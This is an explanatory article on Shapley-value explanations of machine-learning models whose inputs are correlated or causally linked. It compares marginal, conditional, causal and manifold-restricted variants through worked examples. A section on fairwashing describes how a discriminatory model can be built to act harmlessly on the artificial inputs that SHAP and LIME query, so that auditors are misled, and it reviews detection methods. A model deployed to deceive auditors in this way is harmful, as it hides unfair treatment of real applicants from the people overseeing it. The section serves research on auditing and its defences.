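# Shapley Value Explanations When Inputs Are Causally and Temporally Coupled

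## Shapley values and inputs that depend on one another

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a jointly produced result among those who produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve by acting together. Machine-learning researchers later adopted it to explain model outputs. A trained model takes several inputs, called features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns an output, such as a risk score. The Shapley value divides that output among the features. Each feature's share, called its attribution, measures how much the feature's value raised or lowered the output.

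A Shapley attribution depends on what the model would output if some of its features were missing. When features are independent of one another, the usual ways of defining that output agree. But many real features are coupled, meaning that their values depend on one another through causation, a common cause, time or feedback. For example, season affects temperature, one disease causes two symptoms, this minute's pressure is close to last minute's, and a robot's next camera image depends on where the robot has just moved. For coupled features, there are several defensible ways to define the output, and they can give different attributions for the same model and input.

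### Coalition games and the Shapley formula

A coalition game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a characteristic function $v$, which assigns a number $v(S)$ to every subset, or coalition, $S$ of the players. This number is what the coalition's members achieve without the other players.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) give a parliamentary example in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a motion needs a simple majority of the 100. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the parties in $S$ can pass a motion together and 0 if they cannot. No party can pass a motion alone, but any two can, since even 49 and 2 make 51. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join raises its value from 0 to 1, and the other two contribute nothing. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders,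 so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and party C has as much voting power as party A despite holding only 2 seats.

The general rule is the same calculation with more players. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the amount by which $v$ changes when the player joins, and the Shapley value is the average of that amount over all orders in which the players could join. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Grouping together the orders in which the same players come before player $i$ gives the usual formula:

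$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{S\not\ni i}s!\,(n-1-s)!\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum covers every coalition $S$ that does not contain $i$, and $s$ is the number of players in $S$. The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$. The product $s!\,(n-1-s)!$ counts the orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$, because the players before $i$ can be arranged in $s!$ ways and the players after $i$ in $(n-1-s)!$ ways. Dividing by $n!$, the number of all possible orders, turns these counts into weights that add up to 1. With two players, both weights are 1/2. With thirty players, the formula needs $v$ for about a billion coalitions, so software usually estimates the sum or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

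Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The players' shares add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the difference between what everyone achieves and what the empty coalition achieves.
- **Symmetry.** Two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same share.
- **Linearity.** If a game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.
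- **Null player.** A player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.

The null-player axiom is independent of efficiency, symmetry and linearity, although Beechey and colleagues describe it as a consequence of them. Splitting the total equally among all players satisfies those three axioms but still gives a share to a player who contributes nothing. This matters for coupled features because much of the argument about them concerns whether a particular feature has contributed nothing.

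### From a prediction to a game

The method that made Shapley values common in machine learning is SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It explains one prediction at a time. Take a model $f$ and a particular input $x$. The players are the features, each with the value it has in $x$. When all the features are known, the output is simply the prediction, so $v(N)=f(x)$. When none is known, the best available figure is the model's average output, so $v(\varnothing)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, where $X$ is an input drawn at random from the data. By efficiency, the attributions then add up to the gap between this prediction and the average one:

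$$f(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)]+\sum_{i}\phi_i$$

The analogy with parliament fails for coalitions that contain only some of the inputs. When a party is absent from a vote, parliament's rules determine what happens. A model, however, is a function of complete inputs. A program that takes two arguments does not run on one, and nothing in its code determines what it would return if it did.

One way to evaluate a model without some of its features is to train a new model for every subset of features. An older technique, Shapley regression values, does this for linear models, but the resulting attributions describe a whole family of models, most of which nobody uses. Another way is to replace each missing feature with a fixed value, such as zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) shows that the attributions can then depend on an arbitrary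 choice of how to code the data. Its example is a linear model that includes gender as an input and makes a prediction for a man. If men are coded as 0, the replacement matches his actual value and gender receives an attribution of zero. If men are coded as 1, and the model is adjusted to give the same predictions, gender receives −10.

Most methods therefore draw the missing features many times from a background distribution, run the model on each completed input and average the outputs. This leaves the choice of distribution. Lundberg and Lee defined $v(S)$ as the average output over inputs that share the known values. This is hard to compute, so they proposed an approximation that treats the features as independent and draws the missing ones without regard to the known ones. Their paper thus contained two characteristic functions, the definition and the approximation, and Chen and colleagues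 trace the later split into rival variants to this.

The axioms specify how to divide the value of a game only once the game is defined, so they cannot determine which of the two functions is right. Each choice of $v$ has its own unique Shapley values. A survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, calls the choice of $v$ "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution. According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), neither function is right in general, and the choice should depend on the application.

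### Observing a value and setting it

Some of the proposed answers rely on causal graphs, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from a cause to whatever it directly affects. An equation gives each variable's value in terms of its direct causes and background factors outside the graph. Pearl (2009) stresses in *Causal inference in statistics* that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because drawing an arrow allows for an influence of any strength, while leaving one out means assuming there is no direct influence.

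The graph lets us distinguish between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced the operator $do(X=x)$ to represent setting the value. It replaces the equation that normally determines $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into $X$ and keeps the arrows out of it.

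Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, use a garden sprinkler to illustrate the difference between observing an input and setting it. The season affects both whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, and rain and sprinkler both wet the pavement. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry and that it has probably not rained, but someone who switches it on learns nothing about the season. With invented numbers, suppose that dry and wet seasons are equally likely, that the sprinkler is on for 80% of days in the dry season and 20% in the wet, and that it rains on 10% of dry-season days and 60% of wet-season days. Suppose also that rain and sprinkler are independent within a season. Then 80% of the days when the sprinkler is on fall in the dry season, so $P(\text{rain}\mid\text{on})=0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=0.20$.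 If a person turns the sprinkler on regardless of season, the chance of rain stays at its overall level, so $P(\text{rain}\mid do(\text{on}))=0.35$.

Unlike the rain, the pavement lies downstream of the sprinkler, so switching the sprinkler on changes how likely the pavement is to be wet. Intervening on a variable changes its effects but not its causes, whereas observing it gives evidence about both. A table of past data is not enough, in general, to determine which variables are causes and which are effects. Pearl's rule is that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test.

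### Policies and closed loops

Many of the models that people want to explain act repeatedly. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to probabilities of actions. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and acts, the surroundings change, and the agent observes again. A rollout is a complete sequence of these steps. The system is a closed loop if the policy's actions change its later inputs, as when a thermostat switches on a heater and then reads a higher temperature. Shapley values apply to a single step of a policy just as they apply to any other model, with the action or its probability as the output. Feedback from actions to inputs raises further problems. Papers on Shapley values often call $v$ the "value function", but in reinforcement learning, the training of policies by reward, that term means the total future reward an agent can expect. Calling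 $v$ the "characteristic function" avoids the confusion.

### Two meanings of "interventional"

The word "interventional" causes worse confusion, because it can refer to changing a model's input or changing the thing that the input measures. Suppose a program receives a room's temperature and relative humidity. An engineer can intervene on temperature by overwriting its value in the computer's memory, which leaves the humidity input unchanged, or by heating the room, which also lowers the relative humidity and therefore changes the second input.

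Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a real-world feature from the number that a program receives, and apply the do-operator to the number. Because the program's inputs do not act on one another inside the computer, setting some of them leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, and the result is the same as drawing the missing features without regard to the known ones. The SHAP software adopted the label "interventional" for an option in its explainer for tree-based models. The option requires a background dataset and has been the automatic choice since version 0.47 whenever the user supplies one. According to the documentation, the option follows "the rules dictated by causal inference", but the user never provides a causal graph, and the calculation does not use causal links among the features in the world.

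In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) meant the second kind of intervention, the one that heats the room. They chose the word "causal" because "interventional" was already used for something else. Chen and colleagues later replaced "interventional" with "marginal" to avoid the ambiguity, though Sarpong and Commey still use both words for the same thing. The table gives the least ambiguous set of names. In the formulas, $x_S$ stands for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the missing features.

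| Term | Rule | In symbols | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | Draw the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones | $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$ | "interventional" |
| Conditional Shapley values | Draw the missing features from their distribution given the known ones | $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ | "observational", "on-manifold" |
| Causal Shapley values | Set the known features by intervention in a causal graph of the features, so that only their effects respond | $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$ | |
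| Asymmetric Shapley values | Average only over orders in which causes join before their effects | any of the above | |

The method in the last row changes the averaging but not the characteristic function, so it can be combined with either conditioning or intervention, as Heskes and colleagues point out. It drops the symmetry axiom but keeps the other three.

### The two-reading controller

A very small example shows how these variants differ. A controller receives two readings from a sensor, the current one $x_1$ and the previous one $x_2$. It outputs the current reading, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, and never uses $x_2$. The plant it controls changes so slowly that the two readings are always equal. Both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) are off-manifold, meaning that they never occur in the data or in the running system, although the controller would accept them.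 The function and the probabilities come from Janzing and colleagues, who state them without the story about a plant.

At a moment when both readings are 1, the output is 1. The average output is 1/2, so the two readings' attributions must sum to the difference, 1/2. There are four coalitions to evaluate.

With neither reading known, the controller's average output is 1/2, so $v(\varnothing)=1/2$. With both known, the program runs as usual and $v(x_1,x_2)=1$. With only the current reading known, the output doesn't depend on the second argument and would be 1 even if that argument were an off-manifold 0, so $v(x_1)=1$. All the characteristic functions in the table give these three values.

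The fourth is $v(x_2)$, the output when only the previous reading is known. Putting the other three into the Shapley formula leaves it as the only unknown:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[1-\tfrac12\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[1-v(x_2)\bigr]=\tfrac34-\tfrac12\,v(x_2)$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[v(x_2)-\tfrac12\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[1-1\bigr]=\tfrac12\,v(x_2)-\tfrac14$$

The two Shapley values always add up to 1/2, as efficiency requires. If the previous reading joins second, it adds nothing, because the current reading has already brought the output to 1. Any credit it receives must come from joining first, where its contribution is $v(x_2)-1/2$. Calculating this requires filling in the current reading, the only input the program uses, while knowing only that the previous reading was 1. The variants differ in how they do this.

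## Replacing missing features independently of the known ones

The most widely used answer disregards whatever the previous reading reveals about the current one. To calculate $v(x_2)$, the software keeps the previous reading at 1, takes current readings at random from past data, runs the controller on each pair and averages the outputs. Marginal Shapley values apply the same recipe to any model:

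$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

The known features keep their values from the input being explained, and the missing ones take values from randomly chosen rows of the background data. All the missing values usually come from the same row, so they are consistent with one another but may not be consistent with the known values. For example, if a patient's age is known, blood pressure and cholesterol both come from another patient, who may be any age.

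Most common software packages, including SHAP, replace missing features independently of the known ones, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). A variant draws each missing feature separately, which also breaks the links among the missing features. Analysts who judged several Shapley variants in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found this one the clearest, even though it creates still more artificial inputs.

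### The causal argument for marginal sampling

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal sampling, which Lundberg and Lee treated as a convenient approximation, computes the right quantity, and that researchers who try to improve SHAP by approximating the conditional distribution more closely make it worse. Their argument has three premises.

One argument for replacing missing features independently of the known ones is that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the things those inputs measure. A disease causes a patient's symptoms, but in a diagnostic program the recorded symptoms cause the estimate of the disease. An explanation of the program concerns how the recorded symptoms affect that estimate.

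The next premise is that a feature's contribution is the effect of setting the corresponding input. Treating the features in $S$ as known then means intervening on the program to fix those inputs at $x_S$, and dropping a feature means leaving it out of the intervention.

The last premise is the one already mentioned, that inputs do not act on one another inside the computer, so fixing some leaves the distribution of the rest unchanged. It follows that

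$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

which is the marginal characteristic function. Nobody needs a causal graph of the outside world to compute it.

The premises about the computer are hard to dispute. The premise about setting inputs depends on which question we choose to ask, and people can reasonably choose another. In the earlier room example, someone could ask about turning up the heating instead of overwriting the temperature input.

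For anyone who accepts the argument, its main attraction is that an input the program never uses always gets zero. Adding such an input to a coalition cannot change the output, so all its marginal contributions are zero. In the two-reading controller, fixing the previous reading at 1 leaves the current reading equally likely to be 0 or 1, so $v(x_2)=1/2$. The formulas from the previous section then give

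$$\phi_1=\tfrac34-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12-\tfrac14=0$$

Replacing missing features independently gives the current reading all the credit, which matches the code. Conditional sampling gives some credit to the reading the code doesn't use, which is why Janzing and colleagues use the example to argue against this method.

Marginal values are also easy to interpret for a linear model, $f(x)=\alpha_0+\sum_j\alpha_jx_j$. Fixing feature $j$ changes the average output by $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$ whichever features are already known, so its Shapley value is the coefficient times the feature's deviation from its average. Janzing and colleagues compared estimates from two software packages with this quantity, on simulated data and smartphone motion data. The marginal estimates came much closer to it than the conditional ones. But the marginal Shapley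 value of a linear model equals this quantity by definition, so the experiment could hardly have favoured conditional sampling, and the case for marginal values still rests on its premises.

### Queries on inputs that never occur

To find $v(x_2)$, the software ran the controller on the off-manifold input (0,1). This was harmless because the controller doesn't use its second input. Most models use all their inputs, and marginal sampling regularly gives them combinations that make no sense. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of a person in census data recorded as both never married and a husband. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, mentions a driver's licence held by someone under 16. In malware detection, the features of a program file depend on one another because they come from a single executable. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation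 Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) notes that SHAP runs the detector on hybrids of two files that resemble neither real malware nor real harmless software.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, explain why replacing missing features independently is a problem. Suppose a dataset has features $X_1$ and $X_2$ and an engineered feature $X_3=X_1X_2$. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are known and $X_3$ is taken from another row, $X_3$ will almost certainly not equal $X_1X_2$. No such input appeared in training, so the model's output is an extrapolation that may have nothing to do with what it learned, yet it is still included in the average.

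A second controller shows how large the effect can be. It takes the same two readings and computes

$$g(x_1,x_2)=x_1+10(x_1-x_2)$$

The two readings are always equal in this plant, so the second term is always zero and $g$ outputs the current reading, just as $f$ does. No record of the plant's operation could show which controller was installed. At the moment when both readings are 1, the marginal method gives these coalition values:

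| Known readings | Inputs on which the program runs | $v$ for $f$ | $v$ for $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0,0) and (1,1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Current | (1,0) and (1,1) | 1 | (11 + 1)/2 = 6 |
| Previous | (0,1) and (1,1) | 1/2 | (−10 + 1)/2 = −4.5 |
| Both | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley formula then gives, for $g$,

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[6-\tfrac12\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[1-(-4.5)\bigr]=5.5$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[-4.5-\tfrac12\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[1-6\bigr]=-5$$

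The attributions add up to 1/2, as they must. But the current reading appears to push the output up by a large amount, and the previous reading to push it down by nearly as much, even though the controller only ever outputs 0 or 1. Replacing the 10 with another number $k$ changes the attributions to $(1+k)/2$ and $-k/2$. Controllers that behave identically in operation can therefore have marginal attributions of any size.

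Training would not settle the choice between $f$ and $g$, since both fit every example equally well. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove a general version of this result. They measure the distance between two models by the average squared difference of their outputs on the data, so $f$ and $g$ are at distance zero. When features depend on one another, marginal explanations can be ill-defined, meaning that models at zero distance have different explanations, or unstable, meaning that a tiny change in a model produces an enormous change in its explanation. Conditional explanations don't have these problems. A company that regularly retrains a model may therefore see the marginal explanations shift even though the predictions hardly change.

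The effect also appears in models that weren't designed to show it. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) describes a test of an outlier detector on synthetic data. In normal cases every feature is a noisy reading of one hidden quantity, so the features agree closely. For the outliers, five known features should receive the five largest attributions. Sampling that respected the links between features identified those five in the paper's example, whereas marginal sampling frequently produced wrong explanations. These errors arose because the model's outputs followed a very different distribution on the mixed inputs than on real data.

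### Models built to mislead SHAP

If an explanation depends mostly on inputs that never occur, someone who controls the model's behaviour on those inputs can control the explanation. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this for SHAP and for LIME, which also explains a prediction by running the model on altered copies of the input. In the paper's scenario, a lender or a court supplier wants to pass an audit with a discriminatory model. The model decides by race or gender when an input looks like a real person, and follows a harmless rule when it looks artificial. Most of the explanation method's queries look artificial and so trigger the harmless rule, although the model applies only the discriminatory rule to real applicants.

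They tested this on data about criminal defendants, crime rates in American communities, and German borrowers. The original model used only the sensitive feature. After the change, SHAP no longer ranked that feature first for 67% to 100% of test cases, depending on the dataset and the harmless rule. LIME was easier to fool. SHAP's attributions must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread credit over several features and leave some on the sensitive one. The models built to fool SHAP were also imperfect copies of the original discriminatory model, agreeing with it on only 75% to 91% of new cases.

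Researchers now call such deception "fairwashing", a term that also covers other ways of making an unfair model look fair. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that fairwashing remains possible even when a model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations computed from outside and does not inspect the model itself. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing in general, despite several detection strategies.

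Detection has improved for the specific attack that Slack and colleagues described. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) propose AXE, a test that uses only real data. AXE scores an explanation by how well its highest-ranked features predict the model's output. For each case, it finds the real cases with the most similar values of those features and checks whether the model's outputs on them predict its output on the case in question. Rawal and colleagues rebuilt the attack in ten versions, on the same three datasets, and compared an explanation that highlighted the protected feature with explanations that highlighted a decoy. AXE scored the correct explanation higher all ten times. Two older quality measures, which alter inputs much as SHAP does, were wrong in half of their comparisons.

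AXE evaluates existing explanations but does not produce them. It also depends on the competing features carrying different information. In the two-reading controller, either reading alone predicts the output perfectly, so AXE would give a perfect score to an explanation that named the reading the controller does not use.

### The case for counting off-manifold behaviour

Defenders of marginal values can reply that $g$ does contain the term $10(x_1-x_2)$. If a loose wire makes the current reading drop to 0 when the previous one was 1, $f$ outputs 0 and $g$ outputs −10. An engineer choosing which controller to install would want to know this, and could get a warning from the attributions of 5.5 and −5 but not from the operating record. Unseen inputs may also occur when the system moves to a new site. Miroshnikov and colleagues therefore recommend marginal values when the model itself needs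 explaining. Even Rawal and colleagues, who hold that explanations of real cases should not depend on off-manifold behaviour, accept that models that differ off the manifold use different features there.

Rozenfeld goes further and calls the difficulties practical rather than conceptual, because they come from sparse data or a model that extrapolates badly, and both problems can often be at least partly fixed. This is less convincing for $g$, because more data from the plant would never include the pair (0,1), and there is no correct output for $g$ to extrapolate to.

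The defence works well for someone debugging a program, who cares about everything the program might do, but badly for a rejected loan applicant or an auditor, who wants to know how the model decides about real people. For them, the model's treatment of people who could not exist is at best a distraction.

### Restricting the intervention to plausible inputs

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, tried to keep the causal reasoning and remove the impossible inputs. Two of them had also written the paper with Janzing. Their method, ManifoldShap, uses the characteristic function

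$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,\big|\,do(X_S=x_S)\text{ and }X\in\mathcal{Z}\bigr]$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is a region of plausible inputs. When the intervention is on the program's inputs, the calculation begins exactly as the marginal one does. The software then discards every completed input that falls outside $\mathcal{Z}$ and averages the outputs on the rest. The user can define $\mathcal{Z}$ as the region where the data are denser than some threshold, or train a classifier to tell real inputs from artificial ones.

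Under this restriction, if two models differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere in $\mathcal{Z}$, then $v(S)$ differs by at most $\delta$ for every coalition $S$. Each marginal contribution is a difference between two such values, so each attribution differs by at most $2\delta$. Models that agree throughout $\mathcal{Z}$ therefore get identical attributions, even if they differ greatly elsewhere.

In one experiment, Taufiq and colleagues used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model whose output was the first feature. They then changed the model to add five times the second feature, but only outside a region meant to hold 99.9% of the data. Across 500 test cases, interventional values without the restriction never ranked the second feature above the first before the change, but did so in more than half the cases after it. ManifoldShap ranked the second feature higher in 4% of cases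 before the change and about 10% after. The guarantee implies no increase for a model that is unchanged inside $\mathcal{Z}$, so the rise presumably reflects estimation errors or test cases that themselves lay outside the region.

The advantage persisted in a similar test with 100 to 500 features, all strongly correlated. Marginal values ranked the wrong feature first in over 90% of cases, while ManifoldShap ranked the right one first in over 80%. Taufiq and colleagues also repeated Slack and colleagues' attack on the defendant and community data, using decoy features correlated with race. Marginal values ranked a decoy first more often than race, while ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked a decoy first.

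In the two-reading controller, let $\mathcal{Z}$ contain only the two pairs that occur, (0,0) and (1,1). With the previous reading fixed at 1, the software discards (0,1) and keeps (1,1), so $v(x_2)=1$ and each reading gets 1/4. The same calculation for $g$ also gives each reading 1/4. ManifoldShap has removed the strange attributions for $g$, but it now gives credit to $f$'s previous reading, which $f$ never uses.

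Taufiq and colleagues defend such results. A model that does use the second input could behave identically everywhere in $\mathcal{Z}$, as $g$ does, so behaviour in $\mathcal{Z}$ cannot justify an attribution of zero. This position is coherent, but it gives up the property that made marginal values attractive, which is that an unused input always receives zero. ManifoldShap guarantees this only if the plausible range of each feature does not depend on the others, and coupled features usually violate that condition. The problem grows with the strength of the coupling, and at a correlation of 0.99 ManifoldShap behaved much like conditional sampling. A larger $\mathcal{Z}$ brings the attributions closer to the marginal ones, but it also readmits the inputs that the method was meant to exclude.

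Choosing $\mathcal{Z}$ is easier when the links between features are exact rules. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) takes such rules from the database behind a model or finds them in the data. In its example, a model rejects a 35-year-old's loan application. The inputs include age and life stage, and age determines life stage, so a 35-year-old is always "middle". Marginal sampling can still combine age 35 with "older", and here it makes life stage the most important feature, with an attribution of about 0.23. RelShap fills in "middle" whenever the age is known. The attribution of life stage then drops to zero, and age becomes the most important feature.

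In controlled tests with a known answer, RelShap identified the dominant feature where marginal sampling, conditional sampling and ManifoldShap did not. Its rules exclude impossible combinations but can leave in improbable ones. It also has the same trade-off as ManifoldShap. Once age is known, life stage can add nothing, so age receives credit even if life stage is the only input the program reads.

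## Inferring missing features from the known ones

An engineer who knows that the previous reading was 1, and that the plant changes slowly, would infer that the current reading is 1 as well. Conditional Shapley values build this inference into the calculation. They draw the missing features only from cases that share the known values:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

In the two-reading controller, whenever the previous reading was 1 the current one was 1 too, so $v(x_2)=1$. The earlier formulas then give

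$$\phi_1=\tfrac34-\tfrac12\cdot1=\tfrac14,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\cdot1-\tfrac14=\tfrac14$$

The calculation never runs the controller on an off-manifold input. But half the credit now goes to a reading the controller does not use.

### Credit for an unused input

Janzing and colleagues state as a general lemma that a non-zero conditional Shapley value does not imply that the model depends on the feature. They call this a failure of "sensitivity", the requirement that a feature the function does not depend on should get a value of zero.

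The lemma is compatible with the null-player axiom, which all Shapley values satisfy, because that axiom concerns the game and not the model, as sensitivity does. The previous reading is not a null player in the conditional game, because it raises $v$ from 1/2 to 1 when it joins first. Knowing it is enough to predict the controller's output with certainty, even though the controller does not use it. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, therefore separate the axioms of game theory from "functional axioms", which guarantee how an explanation relates to the model's function.

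Conditional values also fail to distinguish policies that use different inputs. Suppose three policies could run the plant. The first outputs the current reading, the second the previous reading, and the third their average. All three output 0 on (0,0) and 1 on (1,1), and the conditional calculation uses no other inputs, so their coalition values and attributions are the same. The controller $g$ from the previous section also gets these attributions.

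| Policy's output | Marginal values (current, previous) | Conditional values (current, previous) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| $x_1+10(x_1-x_2)$ | 5.5, −5 | 1/4, 1/4 |

If the wire carrying the current reading breaks, the policy that outputs $x_1$ fails and the one that outputs $x_2$ keeps working. An engineer could not tell from the conditional values which policy was installed.

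### Measuring information instead of use

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* presents this insensitivity to the model's formula as an advantage. If the other features determine a person's gender, a developer can remove gender from the inputs and have the model infer it from the rest. The rewritten model is exactly as biased as the original, but its marginal value for gender is zero. The conditional value is unchanged because it reflects the information gender carries rather than whether the formula uses it directly.

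The paper tests this on census data, using a neural network trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and then trained further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the dataset, the marginal value for sex fell to zero, but the conditional values were similar for both networks.

The paper also considers a model that has learned the true probability of an outcome, $p(y\mid x)$. Averaging this over the missing features gives $p(y\mid x_S)$, the best possible prediction from the known ones. The attributions then describe how well each feature predicts the outcome. The paper tests this on a survey of drug use, with a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) that predicts LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. It compares the forest's conditional values with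 the results of training a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features and crediting features for the accuracy they added. The two agreed.

For a perfect model, conditional values depend only on the data, not on how the model computes its predictions. This limits their use in detecting bias. Sex would have a non-zero conditional value even in a network that relied on occupation alone, if occupation and sex were correlated. An auditor who finds such a value has reason to investigate, but cannot tell from it whether the developer hid the use of sex or the model used a legitimate feature correlated with sex.

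### A loan model and a search for genes

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* offers a compromise in which marginal values explain a particular model and conditional values explain the world that produced the data, and supports it with two experiments.

The first used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and a logistic regression that predicted default. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when the researchers followed the marginal ranking.

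That result was almost inevitable. In a logistic regression, the log odds are a linear function of the features, so replacing a feature with its average lowers the log odds by exactly the feature's marginal value. The experiment also changed one input and held the others fixed, which a real applicant often cannot do. Taking a better-paid job, for example, may also change an applicant's debts and length of employment.

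The second experiment used gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000 and adding noise, then tried to identify the 40. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that sets most coefficients to zero and tends to keep only some of a group of correlated genes. Marginal Shapley values are zero for the genes the Lasso drops, even those that affect the response. Conditional Shapley values share credit among correlated genes, and they identified more of the 40.

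The advantage disappeared with an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. This model did about as well with marginal values, so conditional values had mainly compensated for the way the Lasso selects genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

### The choice of features changes the answer

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional values a "catch-22". Marginal values depend on inputs unlike any the model was trained on. Conditional values count indirect influence, so someone must decide which features to treat as players, including whether to add features the model does not use.

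A simple loan model illustrates their argument. It approves a loan, with output 1, only if two independent features A and B are both 1, and each is 1 half the time. The average output is 1/4, so for an approved applicant the two features split the remaining 3/4 equally and each gets 3/8. Suppose the auditor then adds a third column, C, which always equals B and which the model ignores. The conditional values become 5/12 for A and 1/6 each for B and C, so even A's share changes, although the model and the applicant are the same. If B is a protected characteristic and C an innocuous proxy for it, adding C more than halves the credit given to the protected characteristic.

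*True to the Model or True to the Data?* gives a similar example with health data. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When the researchers included body mass index in the explanation, it received credit although the model did not use it, and the other features received less. The researchers suggest that such credit could help detect hidden bias, but note that a simple analysis of correlations can also find proxies.

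### The causal objection

Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional approach "fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective". If one feature causes another and a method credits the cause first, the cause gets the amount it adds on its own and the effect gets the rest. In the two-reading controller, a causal arrow from the previous reading to the current one would give the previous reading 1/2 and the current reading 0. An arrow in the opposite direction would reverse these figures. Averaging the two results gives each reading 1/4, which is the conditional answer.

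Conditional values therefore behave as if each correlated feature caused the other. In the controller, one of those arrows would have the present cause the past. When a common cause produces both features, as when one disease causes two symptoms, neither arrow exists. Rozenfeld also gives a formula for a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is $\rho$. If the model ignores $X_1$ and gives $X_2$ a coefficient of $\beta_2$, the conditional value of $X_1$ is still

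$$\phi_1=\frac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_2x_1$$

This follows from the correlation alone, whatever produced it.

The algebra is correct, but "unsound" follows only if an attribution is meant as a causal claim. Rozenfeld assumes it is, on the grounds that explainability is ultimately about causality. Someone who reads $v(S)$ as an observer's best guess at the output makes no such claim, just as a doctor who infers one symptom from another does not claim that one causes the other. The objection does rule out one common use of these values, advising people on what to change, because changing a feature that merely carries information may not affect the model's output.

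### Does the application settle the dispute?

A recent simulation supports the view that the two methods measure different things. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, used the model $f(x)=2x_1+x_3$ and an unused feature $x_2$ whose correlation with $x_1$ was 0.8. Gnasso measured a feature's importance by how much knowing it reduces the squared error in predicting the model's output across the whole dataset. The exact conditional importance of $x_2$ is 1.28 and its marginal importance is 0. In 60 simulated datasets, $x_2$ was significant every time under the conditional method and 5% of the time under the marginal method. More data would not make the results agree, because each method's estimate is already close to the correct value of a different quantity.

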